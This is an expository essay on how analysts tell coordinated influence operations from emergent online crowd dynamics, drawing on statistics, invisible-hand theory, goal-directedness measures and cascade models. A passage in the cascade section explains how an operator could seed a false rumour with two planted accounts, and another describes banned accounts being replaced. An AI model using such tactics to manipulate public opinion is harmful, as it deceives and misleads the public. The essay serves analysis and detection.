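# Telling deliberate steering from emergent dynamics in online information

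## The question and why surprising patterns do not answer it

When a topic, a candidate or a phrase suddenly spreads online, someone may have arranged it. Governments, companies and political campaigns run networks of false accounts. But crowds also produce sudden, orderly-looking patterns with nobody in charge, because people read, copy and answer one another, and programs increasingly do the same. Telling deliberate steering from emergent dynamics means using traces of online activity to work out how much each contributed to a given outcome. Platforms' security teams face this problem when they decide which accounts to remove, as do journalists and governments when they decide whom to blame. Most of the tools come from statistics, and a few from evolutionary biology and the philosophy of science.

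### Four explanations of one surge

American opposition to data centres, the buildings that house the computers behind AI and other online services, grew quickly in 2026. In a national survey from June 16 to July 19, 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up from 49% in March, according to Novaknown's *China-Linked Bots Didn’t Create America’s Data-Center Revolt* (2026). In late August the social network X announced that its safety team had identified a Chinese "bot farm" of roughly 200,000 accounts, 200 of which were posting about American AI and energy policy. Walker (2026) covered the announcement for the news site Axios in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, and added that polls already showed widespread opposition.

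Darren Linvill, who co-directs Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, looked for the posts by searching stored data from suspended accounts for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that he found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Several of the posts just linked to local news about an electricity auction in which prices had hit their permitted maximum. X's announcement about the bot farm drew 3.2 million views.

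At least four things could explain a surge like this one. An operator may have pushed the topic by running many accounts that pose as separate people. The platform's ranking system may have promoted it. *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media* (Di Marco, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025) describes how, in a feed that ranks posts by engagement, a post that draws reactions becomes more visible and then draws more of them. A common cause, such as rising electricity bills, may have led many people to post about the topic at once without any contact among them. Or users may have prompted one another to post, by reposting and replying, with nobody intending the surge.

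Real cases often mix these. The accounts X described used a common cause, the price of power, as their material. In November 2026, bot accounts spread conspiracy theories about a wave of tech outages, according to an Axios report relayed by Political Wire's *Bots Amplified Conspiracy Theories About Tech Outages* (2026). The outages were real, the public was already anxious, and it was unclear who ran the accounts. Platform data seldom separate these elements because, as Di Marco and colleagues point out, they record what users did but not why, and the ranking system has already shaped what users had the chance to do.

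An *optimizer* is a person, organisation or program that chooses its actions because they move some outcome toward a target. *Steering* is an optimizer's influence on an aggregate outcome that it aims at. An operator who tries to move public opinion and fails has only attempted steering. *Diffuse optimization pressure* is steering spread over many small acts, none of which looks remarkable alone. Two hundred accounts that each post a couple of links would be an example, if the links had any effect. *Emergent dynamics* are aggregate patterns that many actors produce by reacting to one another, without anyone aiming at them.

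A *by-product* is an outcome that an optimizer causes while aiming at something else. If a company tunes its feed's ranking system to keep people reading, and anger about data centres does that, the feed will spread the anger. A powerful optimizer helped cause this, but nobody steered the topic.

### Invisible hands and hidden hands

Nozick (1994), in *Invisible-Hand Explanations*, restates a contrast he first drew in 1974 between two ways of explaining such patterns. An invisible-hand explanation shows how people produced a seemingly designed pattern without having it in mind. A hidden-hand explanation shows that somebody planned events that look accidental or unrelated. Nozick remarks that hidden-hand explanations tend toward theories of a ruling class or, at the extreme, a conspiracy.

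He singles out two invisible-hand mechanisms. A filtering process eliminates whatever does not fit a pattern, so only fitting cases remain. In an equilibrium process, each part adjusts to its neighbours, which changes the conditions they must adjust to, until the local adjustments add up to a pattern.

Nozick also raises a case that fits neither label well, and he leaves open what to call it. Someone may design an institution so that people pursuing their own ends inside it produce a pattern that only the designers can see. A ranking system can be such an institution, and whether its effect on a topic counts as steering depends on what its designers intended.

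To explain a pattern, an invisible-hand explanation has to meet conditions that Edna Ullmann-Margalit set out in 1978 and that Curren (1987) reports and revises in *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered*. The pattern must look like the result of design. The explanation must supply a mechanism that combines the separate actions of individuals who neither foresee nor intend the overall result. Each stage of the explanation must also read like the ordinary course of events, with no stroke of luck or unexplained cooperation.

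Her most detailed example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Seventy households, 35 black and 35 white, stand in random order along a line. Each wants only to avoid being in the minority among its neighbours within four houses on either side, and a dissatisfied household moves to the nearest spot that satisfies it. Two rounds of moving produce six stable segregated clusters, although no household wanted segregation.

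Curren thinks that the ban on foresight and intention goes too far. A trader may foresee the price of beets, and even try to push it there, without having any real effect on it. Curren argues that a pattern is emergent as long as no individual or group has the power to produce it, tries to produce it and foresees it, all three together. His version suits online cases better. Thousands of users may post a hashtag hoping, and correctly expecting, that it will trend, and the trend can still be emergent if none of them could have brought it about.

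Ullmann-Margalit also recognised a second, evolutionary kind of explanation, which accounts for why a pattern persists rather than how it arose. Ullmann-Margalit (1997), in *The Invisible Hand And The Cunning Of Reason*, traces some of the political misuse of the invisible-hand idea to confusing the two. The same mistake is easy to make online. An operator may plant a slogan that survives only because ordinary users like it, in which case evidence about its survival is of little use in determining its origin.

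A well-constructed invisible-hand story may also be false. It shows that a crowd could have produced the pattern, but finding out whether a crowd did requires comparing the story with data.

### Null models, p-values and base rates

Analysts usually start with a *null model*, a statistical description of what the data would look like without whatever they are testing for. They use it to compute a *p-value*, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the observed data if the null model is true.

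In *How Not to Detect Design*, Fitelson, Stephens and Sober discuss a case that shows the method at its best. Nicholas Caputo, a Democrat in New Jersey, had the job of deciding which party came first on the ballot, a position that brings extra votes. In 40 of 41 elections he listed the Democrats first. He claimed to have drawn from an urn that gave both parties the same chance, but the judges did not believe him. If the draws were fair, there were 2^41 equally probable sequences, of which only 42 put the Democrats first 40 times or more. The p-value is 42/2^41, or about 1 in 52 billion.

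Unlike a p-value, which involves only one hypothesis, a *likelihood ratio* compares two by dividing the probability of the data under one by their probability under the other. If an official who rigs the order puts his own party first 95% of the time, Caputo's record is about 14 billion times more probable under rigging than under fair draws.

Neither number is the probability that someone cheated. Calculating that probability also requires the *base rate*, the share of all cases that involve cheating. Suppose that operators are behind 1 surge in 200, and that a detector flags 90% of operated surges and 5% of organic ones. Among 20,000 surges, 100 are operated, and the detector flags 90 of them. The other 19,900 are organic, and it flags 995 of those. Operators are therefore behind 90 of the 1,085 flagged surges, or about 8%.

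The same calculation is quicker in odds. The odds start at 1 to 199, and the flag has a likelihood ratio of 90/5 = 18, so the flag raises them to 18 to 199. A second flag, from a detector of the same quality, would raise the probability to about 62%, but only if the two detectors' errors were independent. Two detectors that both respond to sudden bursts of posting will mostly raise the same false alarms.

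The 5% in this example works just like the customary threshold of p < 0.05. An analyst who treats every surge below that threshold as operated will be wrong roughly eleven times in twelve. The same detector is much more reliable when operations are common. If one surge in ten is operated, two thirds of the flagged surges will be operated.

Reported figures also depend on the error rates of the classifier that produced them. During the 2026 race for governor of Georgia, a company classified as many as 1 in 4 replies on X as coming from inauthentic accounts in some periods, according to WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026). If the company's classifier catches 90% of inauthentic replies and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones, a flagged share of 25% means about 24% were inauthentic. If it wrongly flags 20% of genuine replies, the true share is about 7%, and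 most of the flagged replies came from real people. The accounts also targeted both candidates, which fits poorly with a single operator trying to elect one of them.

### From "improbable" to "designed"

Many accusations of steering skip all this and argue straight from improbability: so many accounts could not have posted the same thing in the same hour by coincidence, so somebody organised it. William Dembski, a leading figure in the intelligent design movement, which holds that living things show signs of a designer, gave this form of argument its most explicit statement. He called it the explanatory filter. In the reconstruction by Fitelson and colleagues, it runs as follows:

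1. Every event is due to regularity, chance or design. These exclude one another, and there is no fourth option.
2. Regularity is a simpler explanation than chance, and chance a simpler one than design, so one considers them in that order.
3. If the event is highly probable, accept regularity. Otherwise move on.
4. If the event is sufficiently improbable under chance, and is also "specified" (roughly, it fits a description that one can form from background knowledge), reject chance. Otherwise accept chance.
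5. If regularity and chance are both gone, accept design.

The first premise fails for most online cases because the filter does not allow mixed explanations. When an operator amplifies a real grievance, both the amplification and the grievance help explain the event. The fourth premise requires rejecting chance as a whole category. That would take a complete list of the chance processes that might have produced the event, and nobody has such a list for a social network.

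If a theory rules something out and it happens anyway, the theory is false, but Sober shows in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* that no such rule holds when the theory merely makes the event improbable. The chance of drawing the seven of hearts from a normal deck is 1 in 52, and drawing it is no reason to doubt that the deck is normal. An improbable event may even support the theory that makes it improbable. In an example Sober borrows from the statistician Richard Royall, one urn contains 2% white balls and another 0.0001%, and you draw a white ball from one of them without knowing which it is. A white ball is improbable if you have the first urn, yet drawing one favours the first urn by 20,000 to 1.

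On this view, an observation is evidence for one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first. The design hypothesis therefore has to predict the data too, which requires assumptions about what the designer wants and can do. Sober insists that these assumptions need independent support. Without it, one could say that an operator wanted exactly this surge and had the means to produce it, or that crowd dynamics produced exactly this surge, and either claim would build the observation into the hypothesis. The case against Caputo was strong because, before anyone counted the 41 elections, people knew his party, his power over the ballot and the advantage of being listed first.

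*Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong* (2022) argues that Sober's restriction on such assumptions is too strict because it would forbid everyday reasoning that is clearly valid, and that the biological design argument fails because it conflicts with the evidence. The objection has some force online. If a thousand new accounts posted the same misspelled sentence in the same second, one could reasonably infer a single controller without any idea of the controller's purpose. But this supports only a claim of common control. To claim steering is to claim that somebody was aiming at a particular outcome, and Sober's restriction seems right for that claim.

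Investigators can also often meet this demand. Sober accepts inferences to human design because people know a good deal about what humans want and make. In the data-centre case, if a Chinese operator drove the rise in opposition, its posts should have reached an audience while opinion was changing. Linvill found posts from January that reached nobody, and the measured rise came after March. This finding is much more probable if the operator tried and failed than if it drove the rise. It is not decisive, because a search for one hashtag could have missed more active accounts among the 200. However, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had banned a separate operation of likely Chinese origin on the same theme in June, and Novaknown reports that OpenAI also found no evidence of meaningful reach beyond that operation's own network.

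Rejecting one null model does not establish that there is an optimizer, however small the p-value. Suppose a burst of identical slogans has a probability of 1 in a million if accounts post independently, 1 in 50 if users copy what they see, and 1 in 20 if an operator is at work. The burst is 50,000 times as likely with an operator as with independent posting, but only 2.5 times as likely as with copying. If operators are behind 1 surge in 200 and copying is behind the rest, the probability that an operator is behind this one is about 1%. Rejecting independence is still correct, and it shows that the accounts influenced one another or had some influence in common.

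## What makes something an optimizer, and how goal-seeking is measured

To judge whether an operator or a crowd is responsible, as in the example of the identical slogans, one needs some idea of what an operator would do that a crowd would not. Three general accounts of goal-seeking help. One is about how a system responds to disturbance, and the other two are about how well a goal predicts the system's behavior.

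### Systems that return to a target

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to evolve toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set of starting configurations, despite disturbances along the way. One example is a short program that computes the square root of two by starting from a guess and repeatedly taking a small step in the direction that reduces the error. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the next steps lead back toward 1.414. Rolling billiard balls have no such tendency. If someone moves one, they will probably come to rest in a quite different arrangement.

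The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier defined optimization as producing outcomes that an agent prefers and that would rarely arise on their own. This definition treats improbability as the sign of optimization, so it is prone to the same mistakes as the explanatory filter. Flint's definition depends on what happens when someone interferes with the system, which can be tested by interfering.

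This definition is broad enough to include systems that contain no optimizer aiming at the final arrangement. A ball in a valley qualifies because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes. Schelling's households arguably qualify too, because if you scatter a few of them after the clusters have formed, the dissatisfied ones will start moving again.

Flint describes three ways in which optimizing systems differ. *Robustness* is the variety and size of the disturbances a system can absorb. *Duality* is how far the part that does the optimizing can be separated from the part it works on. *Retargetability* is whether a tiny change can give the system a different target. The valley system scores higher on all three if it includes a robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom. The robot can lift the ball over a barrier, it is clearly separate from the ball, and flipping one sign in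 its code could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. A tree is very robust, since it can regrow from a stump, but no part of it does the optimizing, and giving it a different target would require editing the DNA in all its cells at once.

Retargetability is probably the most useful of these for assessing a suspected campaign. An operator who directs 200 accounts can switch them all to another topic with a single instruction, and the same would hold for AI agents given a shared goal by one operator. To redirect a crowd, someone would have to persuade its members separately or change something they all see.

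Removing parts is a poor way to find the optimizer. Someone working to make money will stop if their liver fails, but the liver isn't pursuing money. Flint thinks the question of which part is "doing" the optimizing often has no answer. Likewise, if a surge collapses when a platform suspends 50 accounts, the surge depended on those accounts, but their owners may have had a different goal.

### Goals as predictions

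The philosopher Daniel Dennett treated goals as a tool for prediction. Taking what he called the *intentional stance* toward something means treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do whatever serves those desires. The stance is worth taking when it predicts well. It adds nothing for a falling stone, because a wish to reach the ground would not explain why the stone's path is a parabola. It works very well for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, because "it wants to win" predicts a lot and is much shorter than the enormous list of numbers that makes up the program's network. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when the room is cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple.

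Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the idea into a calculation. A *device*, in their terms, follows a rule that maps its situation to its next action. An *agent* picks actions that serve some goal, apart from a certain share of errors. The calculation averages the probability of the observed behaviour over all the devices under consideration, which gives M_d, and over all the agents, which gives M_g. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule then yields:

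P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

One experiment compared two descriptions of a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle was either a device that reacted only to the cell in front of it and to its last move, or an agent heading for one of the balloons. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description was more than 200 million times as probable as the agent description. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was about 940 times as probable. The agent description was about 98,000 times as probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, so even clumsy pursuit of a hard-to-reach goal can be strong evidence of that goal.

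The result also depends on which agents and devices the observer considers. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. The calculation favored the device description by about a trillion to one if agents had to keep a single goal, but favored the agent description by an even larger margin if they could switch goals. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, neither description fitted well, but the calculation included only those two and gave "device" a probability of 92%. Orseau and colleagues therefore call the result a subjective probability.

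Whether something counts as an optimizer also depends on what one treats as the system. A bot that posts the same link whenever a certain keyword appears is a device, but the person who set up 200 of them may be an optimizer. An analyst who tests the accounts one at a time will find only devices.

### Measuring goal-directedness in bits

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how strongly behaviour points to a goal. Their *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) is the extent to which the hypothesis that a decision-maker is pursuing a stated goal predicts its decisions better than random guessing does. The calculation has three steps:

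1. Write down the decisions, the options, and a utility function U that scores each outcome by how well it serves the goal.
2. For every average score that someone could achieve, find the pattern of choices that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. This produces models of goal-seekers at every level of competence, with no further assumptions built in.
3. Take the model that best predicts the actual choices, and subtract the score of a uniform guess.

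In symbols, with π for the decision-maker's actual pattern of choices:

MEG_U(π) = max over m of E_π [ Σ_D ( log m(D | information available at D) − log(1/n_D) ) ]

Here m runs over the models from step 2, the sum runs over the decisions D, n_D is the number of options at decision D, and E_π is the average over the actual behaviour. With base-2 logarithms, the answer is in bits.

Suppose an account repeatedly chooses between sharing a post that helps candidate A and one that helps candidate B, and helps A 90% of the time. Each choice counts as +1 if it helps A and −1 if it doesn't. Under the models from step 2, the probability that the account helps A is then e^β / (e^β + e^−β), where β is the strength of the pursuit. This probability is exactly 90% when β = ln 3, or about 1.10. The average log score of the model with that β is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = −0.47, compared with log₂ ½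 = −1 for a uniform guess, a difference of 0.53 bits per choice.

An account that helps A half the time scores 0 bits, and one that always helps A scores 1 bit, the maximum for two options. An account that helps A 80% of the time, the case MacDermott and colleagues work through, scores 0.28 bits. One that helps A only 10% of the time scores 0.53 bits, because consistent opposition to a goal counts as equally good evidence that the behaviour is not accidental.

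The bits add up over choices. Ten choices at 90% come to 5.3 bits, a likelihood ratio of about 40 to 1 over coin-flipping. An operator who nudges each choice from 50% to 52% produces about 0.0012 bits of evidence per choice, so an analyst would need some 4,600 choices for the same evidence. This is why diffuse optimization pressure is so hard to detect in any one account.

Behavior is also weaker evidence of a goal when the goal is easy to reach. MacDermott and colleagues simulated a walker trying to reach a goal area beside a cliff, and enlarged the area in steps. The walker behaved optimally throughout, but its measured goal-seeking fell as the area grew, because more ways of behaving would have done well. Similarly, promoting a topic that was about to trend anyway is only weak evidence of wanting it to trend.

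There are two serious obstacles to using MEG online. First, it requires testing other policies in the environment, or at least modelling what would have happened under them, so records of past behaviour are not enough. Second, the result depends heavily on which outcome is chosen as the goal. Under MEG, anything that behaves predictably is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, so an account that always posts a slogan gets the maximum score for the goal of posting that slogan.

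### The compensation test

William Powers devised the test for the controlled variable, which interferes with the outcome directly (Powers, Abbott and colleagues, 2011, *Perceptual Control Theory*). The experimenter guesses which variable something is holding steady, disturbs it, predicts how far it should move if nothing resists, and measures how far it does move. If the variable moves much less than predicted, that is the sign of control, and the experimenter looks for whatever pushed it back.

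One example is the guess that a beaver builds its dam to silence the sound of running water. When researchers played that sound through a loudspeaker near some beavers, the beavers piled mud on the loudspeaker.

For a simple feedback loop that has settled down, the prediction is exact:

p = G/(1+G) × r + d/(1+G)

Here p is the value the controller senses, r is its target, d is how far the disturbance would move p if nothing resisted, and G is the *loop gain*, the strength of the correction. Suppose opening a window would cool a room by 10 degrees if the heating could not respond, and the thermostat and heater have a loop gain of 9. The room then cools by 10/(1+9) = 1 degree. The heater also runs harder than before, which shows that it made up the other 9 degrees.

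Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran essentially the same test on 817 markets at Manifold, a website where people bet on future events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. They randomly chose whether to raise each market's price by 5 percentage points, lower it by 5, or leave it alone. Without resistance from other traders, the raised and lowered markets should have stayed 10 points apart on average. The gap was about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. Other traders had undone about 25% of the push in a week and 44% in 60 days. If prices had settled by then, the loop gain was about 0.8, much weaker than the thermostat's.

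Ordinary trading could have pushed these prices back without anyone defending them. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, each trader bets on "yes" when the price is below their own estimate and on "no" when it is above. Markets were harder to move if they had more traders or if their question also appeared on another forecasting site, and both findings fit the model. Someone determined to hold a price at 60% would also push it back, so the experiment alone could not distinguish ordinary trading from manipulation. A change in the news might, because ordinary traders would let the price follow the news, while a manipulator would resist.

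Removing a campaign's accounts is also a disturbance. In June 2020 Twitter, now X, released data on 7,340 accounts that it had removed and linked to the AKP, Turkey's ruling party. Merhi, Rajtmajer and Lee (2021), in *Information Operations in Turkey*, started with 13 accounts that closely resembled the removed ones and collected 7,973 newer accounts from their followers and contacts. They compared names, profiles and contacts across the removed and newer accounts, and classed 169 pairs as a removed account and its direct replacement. Some users announced in their profiles that their old account was gone, and others had labelled an account as a backup before losing the main one.

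This looks like compensation, but counting replaced accounts is not enough to test for it. The test also needs an outcome, such as how many people saw the party's slogans, and a prediction of how far the removals should have reduced it. Suppose the removed accounts had produced 40% of a slogan's views, and total views then fell by only 10%. Three quarters of the expected loss was made up, perhaps by new accounts belonging to the same operator or by ordinary supporters posting more.

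Accounts can also be replaced without an operator. A committed supporter who loses an account has good reason to open another, and Merhi and colleagues cite interviews with self-described pro-government trolls in which the activity turned out to be less centralised than people generally thought. A lack of replacements is weak evidence that no operator exists. The same matching found 151 direct replacements between two releases of accounts from Chinese operations, but only 3 between two releases from Russia's Internet Research Agency, known for its campaign around the 2016 American election. This matching would miss an operator who starts again under unrelated names.

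Compensating for disturbances shows that there is a feedback loop, but the loop may not contain an agent. Thermostats, markets and loyal fan bases all have such loops. Conversely, an operator who posts on a fixed schedule and never looks at the results will not compensate. Flexibility is better evidence of an agent. A heater can only heat, but an operator who loses accounts might buy advertisements, move to another platform or pay celebrities to reach the same outcome. Even so, many supporters with a shared wish, each trying something different, might look the same from outside.

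### Is there anything objective to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that measures of goal-directedness capture an objective property. They argue mostly from a standard example, a mouse in a grid that may or may not want some cheese.

If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse that searches hard and a mouse that wanders aimlessly do equally well, and MEG gives both zero. MacDermott and colleagues proved that nothing can score above zero for an outcome it cannot affect. The accounts whose January posts about American data centres reached nobody would therefore score zero for moving public opinion if they had no means of reaching anyone. That score would be correct as a measure of steering, but not as a measure of intent, because it would be zero whatever their operator wanted.

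Lack of ability causes a similar problem. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate grids to a goal square. It made fewer optimal moves as the grids grew larger and had more walls, presumably because the task was harder and not because its goal was weaker. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that one could correct for this by first measuring ability, then comparing behaviour with the best performance that ability allows.

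The same behaviour can also fit several goals, some more specific than others. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its path through the grid fits all three. An operator who promotes a candidate may want that candidate to win, a rival to lose, or a client to keep paying. One can always add another detail to a goal's description without changing what it predicts about the behaviour so far.

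The most important objection to using MEG online is that it assumes a single decision-maker whose surroundings do not react strategically. On a social network, nearly everyone's best move depends on what others will do. The same is true of two mice in the grid that are watching each other. If one walks away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. With two mice, the diagram of causes contains loops, so the usual calculation no longer works, and the game-theoretic methods that replace it become exponentially harder as the number of possible decisions grows.

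Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes the fit between a system and the observer's model of it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) similarly argues that whether a system counts as an agent depends on where one draws its boundary, which causal variables one uses, and what one counts as pursuing a goal or adapting. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective, and instead ties agency to how a system processes information. This dispute is largely irrelevant here, because nobody doubts that a human operator is an agent, only whether the operator was aiming at the surge.

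The best reply to the critique is to set aside the general question and compare two stated hypotheses. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) does this by defining goal-directedness as a ratio. The numerator is the probability of getting the observed policy by drawing a reward function at random and then picking a near-optimal policy for it. The denominator is the probability of getting it by drawing a policy at random. People can object to either hypothesis, but everyone who accepts both should get the same ratio. Rajcic and Søgaard are themselves open to using such measures as tools, provided that people state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

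As with the burst of slogans, the result can depend on which alternative hypothesis is chosen. Suppose an account helps candidate A in 18 of 20 choices. A goal-seeker who serves A 90% of the time is about 1,600 times as likely to produce that record as a coin-flipper. But suppose A is popular, and a user who copies what is popular would help A 80% of the time. The goal-seeker is only about twice as likely as that user to produce the record. MEG always uses the coin-flipper for comparison, so a high score may only mean that the account copies what is popular.

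Stating both hypotheses also makes the other objections easier to handle. If two goals predict the same posts, their likelihood ratio is 1, and the analyst knows to look for a case where their predictions differ. The crowd hypothesis should include mutual influence, which the analyst can simulate without solving the game. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend simulating many interacting agents to study goal-directed behaviour.

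### Aims, means and by-products

Even strong evidence that someone is pursuing a goal doesn't establish that a particular outcome was the goal. In a demonstration by Powers and colleagues, a ball on a screen drifts sideways, changes shape and rocks up and down, each because of a separate disturbance. The participant picks one of these aspects to hold steady for a minute, using a slider that affects all three equally. The software then almost always identifies the chosen aspect. The slider's movements correlate best with the two aspects the participant is ignoring. This is because the slider cancels the disturbances to the chosen aspect, so that aspect hardly changes, while the other two vary with the slider.

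We risk mistaking a by-product for an operator's aim if we infer the aim from the outcome that most closely follows the operator's activity. The real aim may be to control a variable that changed suspiciously little.

One way to separate an operator's aims from by-products is to ask what the operator would do if its actions had different effects. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) takes its definition of agency from Kenton and colleagues, who describe agents as systems that would change their behaviour if they knew that it affected the world differently. Suppose two networks of accounts promote the same candidate, one to sell advertising and the other to win the election. While posts about the candidate attract paying traffic, the two may look identical. If that traffic stops, the first network will change the subject and the second will carry on. Likewise, a company whose feed spreads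 anger as a by-product would have no reason to keep spreading it once it stopped holding readers.

Means are harder to separate from ends. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a decision can affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, its MEG score for the intermediate outcome is at least as high as its score for the final one. If an operator can influence a vote only by making a hashtag popular, the score for the hashtag will be at least as high as the score for the vote. This doesn't matter for deciding whether someone steered the hashtag, since an operator who pushes it as a means still chooses actions because they make it popular. But we can infer little from a high score about what the operator ultimately wanted.

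Behaviour can also lead an observer to infer a goal that the system does not have. In some of the grids that Arghal and colleagues built, the model needed a key to open a door. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves went toward it. When the model had two equally short routes and a useless key lay on one, it collected the key 67% of the time. It seems more likely that the model picked up keys because they usually matter in such puzzles, an association that no longer served its task, than that it had a goal of collecting them.

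To get past this, Arghal and colleagues also trained classifiers on the model's internal activity. From it they recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the agent and the goal, and some of the agent's upcoming moves. The agent's actions broadly agreed with that map. Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical of looking inside models, because they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that classifiers could not tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. Raw weights are harder to interpret than a model's activity while it runs, so the two results do not conflict. For a campaign run by people, the nearest equivalent to looking inside is reading the operator's instructions and contracts.

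## What crowds produce when nobody steers them

Investigators rarely see an operator's instructions, so they usually have to judge from a surge in attention itself whether a crowd could have produced it without help. Di Marco and colleagues report that on Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, a small fraction of posts gets a disproportionate share of the engagement, and spikes of attention usually last only hours or days. Sudden, lopsided success is therefore normal online, and several lines of research explain how it arises.

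### The same songs in eight worlds

A real surge happens only once, so nobody can check whether it would have happened again under the same conditions. Salganik, Dodds and Watts got around this by running the same market several times (*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, 2006). On their website, 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group at random into eight "worlds", and each participant saw only the counts from their own world, which started at zero for every song.

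In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than among the participants who chose independently. Success was also less predictable. A song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. Because the songs were the same in every group and participants were assigned at random, the extra differences came from people reacting to earlier downloads.

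Salganik and colleagues used a song's popularity among the independent participants as a measure of its quality. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

The researchers first showed the songs in a grid in random order. When they repeated the experiment, participants in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, and both inequality and unpredictability rose. The crowd did not produce the extra inequality entirely by itself, because sorting by popularity is a ranking system, though a very simple one. But the researchers did not favour any song, and the winner was a by-product of their sorting rule.

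A mediocre song reaching the top in one world is weak evidence that the band bought downloads, though someone who saw only that world might well suspect it. Some song had to win, and chance strongly influenced which one did. Even random copying, with no regard for quality, makes popularity very unequal. But the experiment doesn't show how much of any real hit's success is due to chance, because its participants saw no advertising or reviews and could not discuss the songs.

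### When private information stops mattering

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) explained one way a few early choices can determine all later ones. A person is in an *information cascade* when, given what others have done, their best choice no longer depends on their own information.

Imagine people deciding one after another whether to share a rumour, which is as likely to be true as false. They want to share it only if it is true. Each has a private hint that is right 70% of the time, and each can see what earlier people did but not what hints they had. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, go through such a sequence with people called Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan:

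1. Ann has only her own hint. It favours the rumour, so she shares it.
2. Bob can work out Ann's hint from her choice. His own hint also favours the rumour, so he shares it too. If his hint had gone the other way, the two would have cancelled out, and the model assumes that he would then have followed his own.
3. Carol's hint is that the rumour is false. But she can infer two hints in its favour, one of which cancels hers. That leaves a 70% probability that the rumour is true, so she shares it.
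4. Dan knows that Carol would have shared the rumour whatever her hint was, so he learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

A million people could end up sharing the rumour based on two hints. If it is false, there is a 9% chance that the first two people, Ann and Bob, both get misleading hints and a 49% chance that both get correct ones. Otherwise their hints cancel and the next two people start over. The chance that the crowd ends up sharing a false rumour is therefore 9/(9 + 49), or about 16%. If people could see one another's hints, the risk of error would shrink toward zero as more of them joined.

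Cascades also start early. Even when hints are barely better than a coin flip, fewer than four people on average use their own information before a cascade begins.

An operator could exploit this by replacing Ann and Bob with two accounts it controls. If nobody suspects them, the probability that a false rumour takes over rises from 16% to 100%, and everyone who shares it afterwards is a real person making a sensible decision. Only the first two posts would contain evidence of steering. The 1992 paper similarly advises anyone who wants to change a community's habits to concentrate on its early leaders. It also warns that looking for grand causes can be futile when mass behaviour grew out of chance early events.

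A cascade doesn't get stronger as more people join it. In the 1992 version of the model, where undecided people flip a coin, a single piece of public news can break a long cascade, even if the news is slightly less reliable than one person's private hint. So a trend's collapse after a minor correction is not evidence that an operator ended it.

Real crowds are seldom this extreme. Salganik and colleagues describe their results as similar to cascades but not identical. Their participants could listen to a song before downloading it, and the worst songs rarely did well, so private judgement still had some influence.

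### Posts that trigger posts

Other models ignore people's reasons and just count how many posts each post sets off. In a *Hawkes process*, named after the statistician Alan Hawkes, every event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Crane and Sornette (2008), in *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function*, used this version for views of online videos, and it works equally well for posts:

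λ(t) = V(t) + Σ μ_i φ(t − t_i)

Here λ(t) is the rate of posting at time t, and V(t) is the rate of posts prompted by something outside the process, such as a news event. The sum runs over all earlier posts. Post i appears at time t_i and directly triggers μ_i more posts on average. The function φ describes how long people take to react.

The *branching ratio* is the average of μ_i, the number of further posts that a typical post directly triggers. If it is 0.9, one outside post triggers 0.9 others on average, which trigger 0.81, which trigger 0.729, and so on. The total is

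1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10

With a branching ratio of 0.9, one outside post leads to ten posts in all on average, nine of them from the crowd. The total would be 2 with a ratio of 0.5 and 20 with 0.95. At 1 or above, the average total has no limit in the model, although in reality growth stops when people lose interest or there is nobody new to reach.

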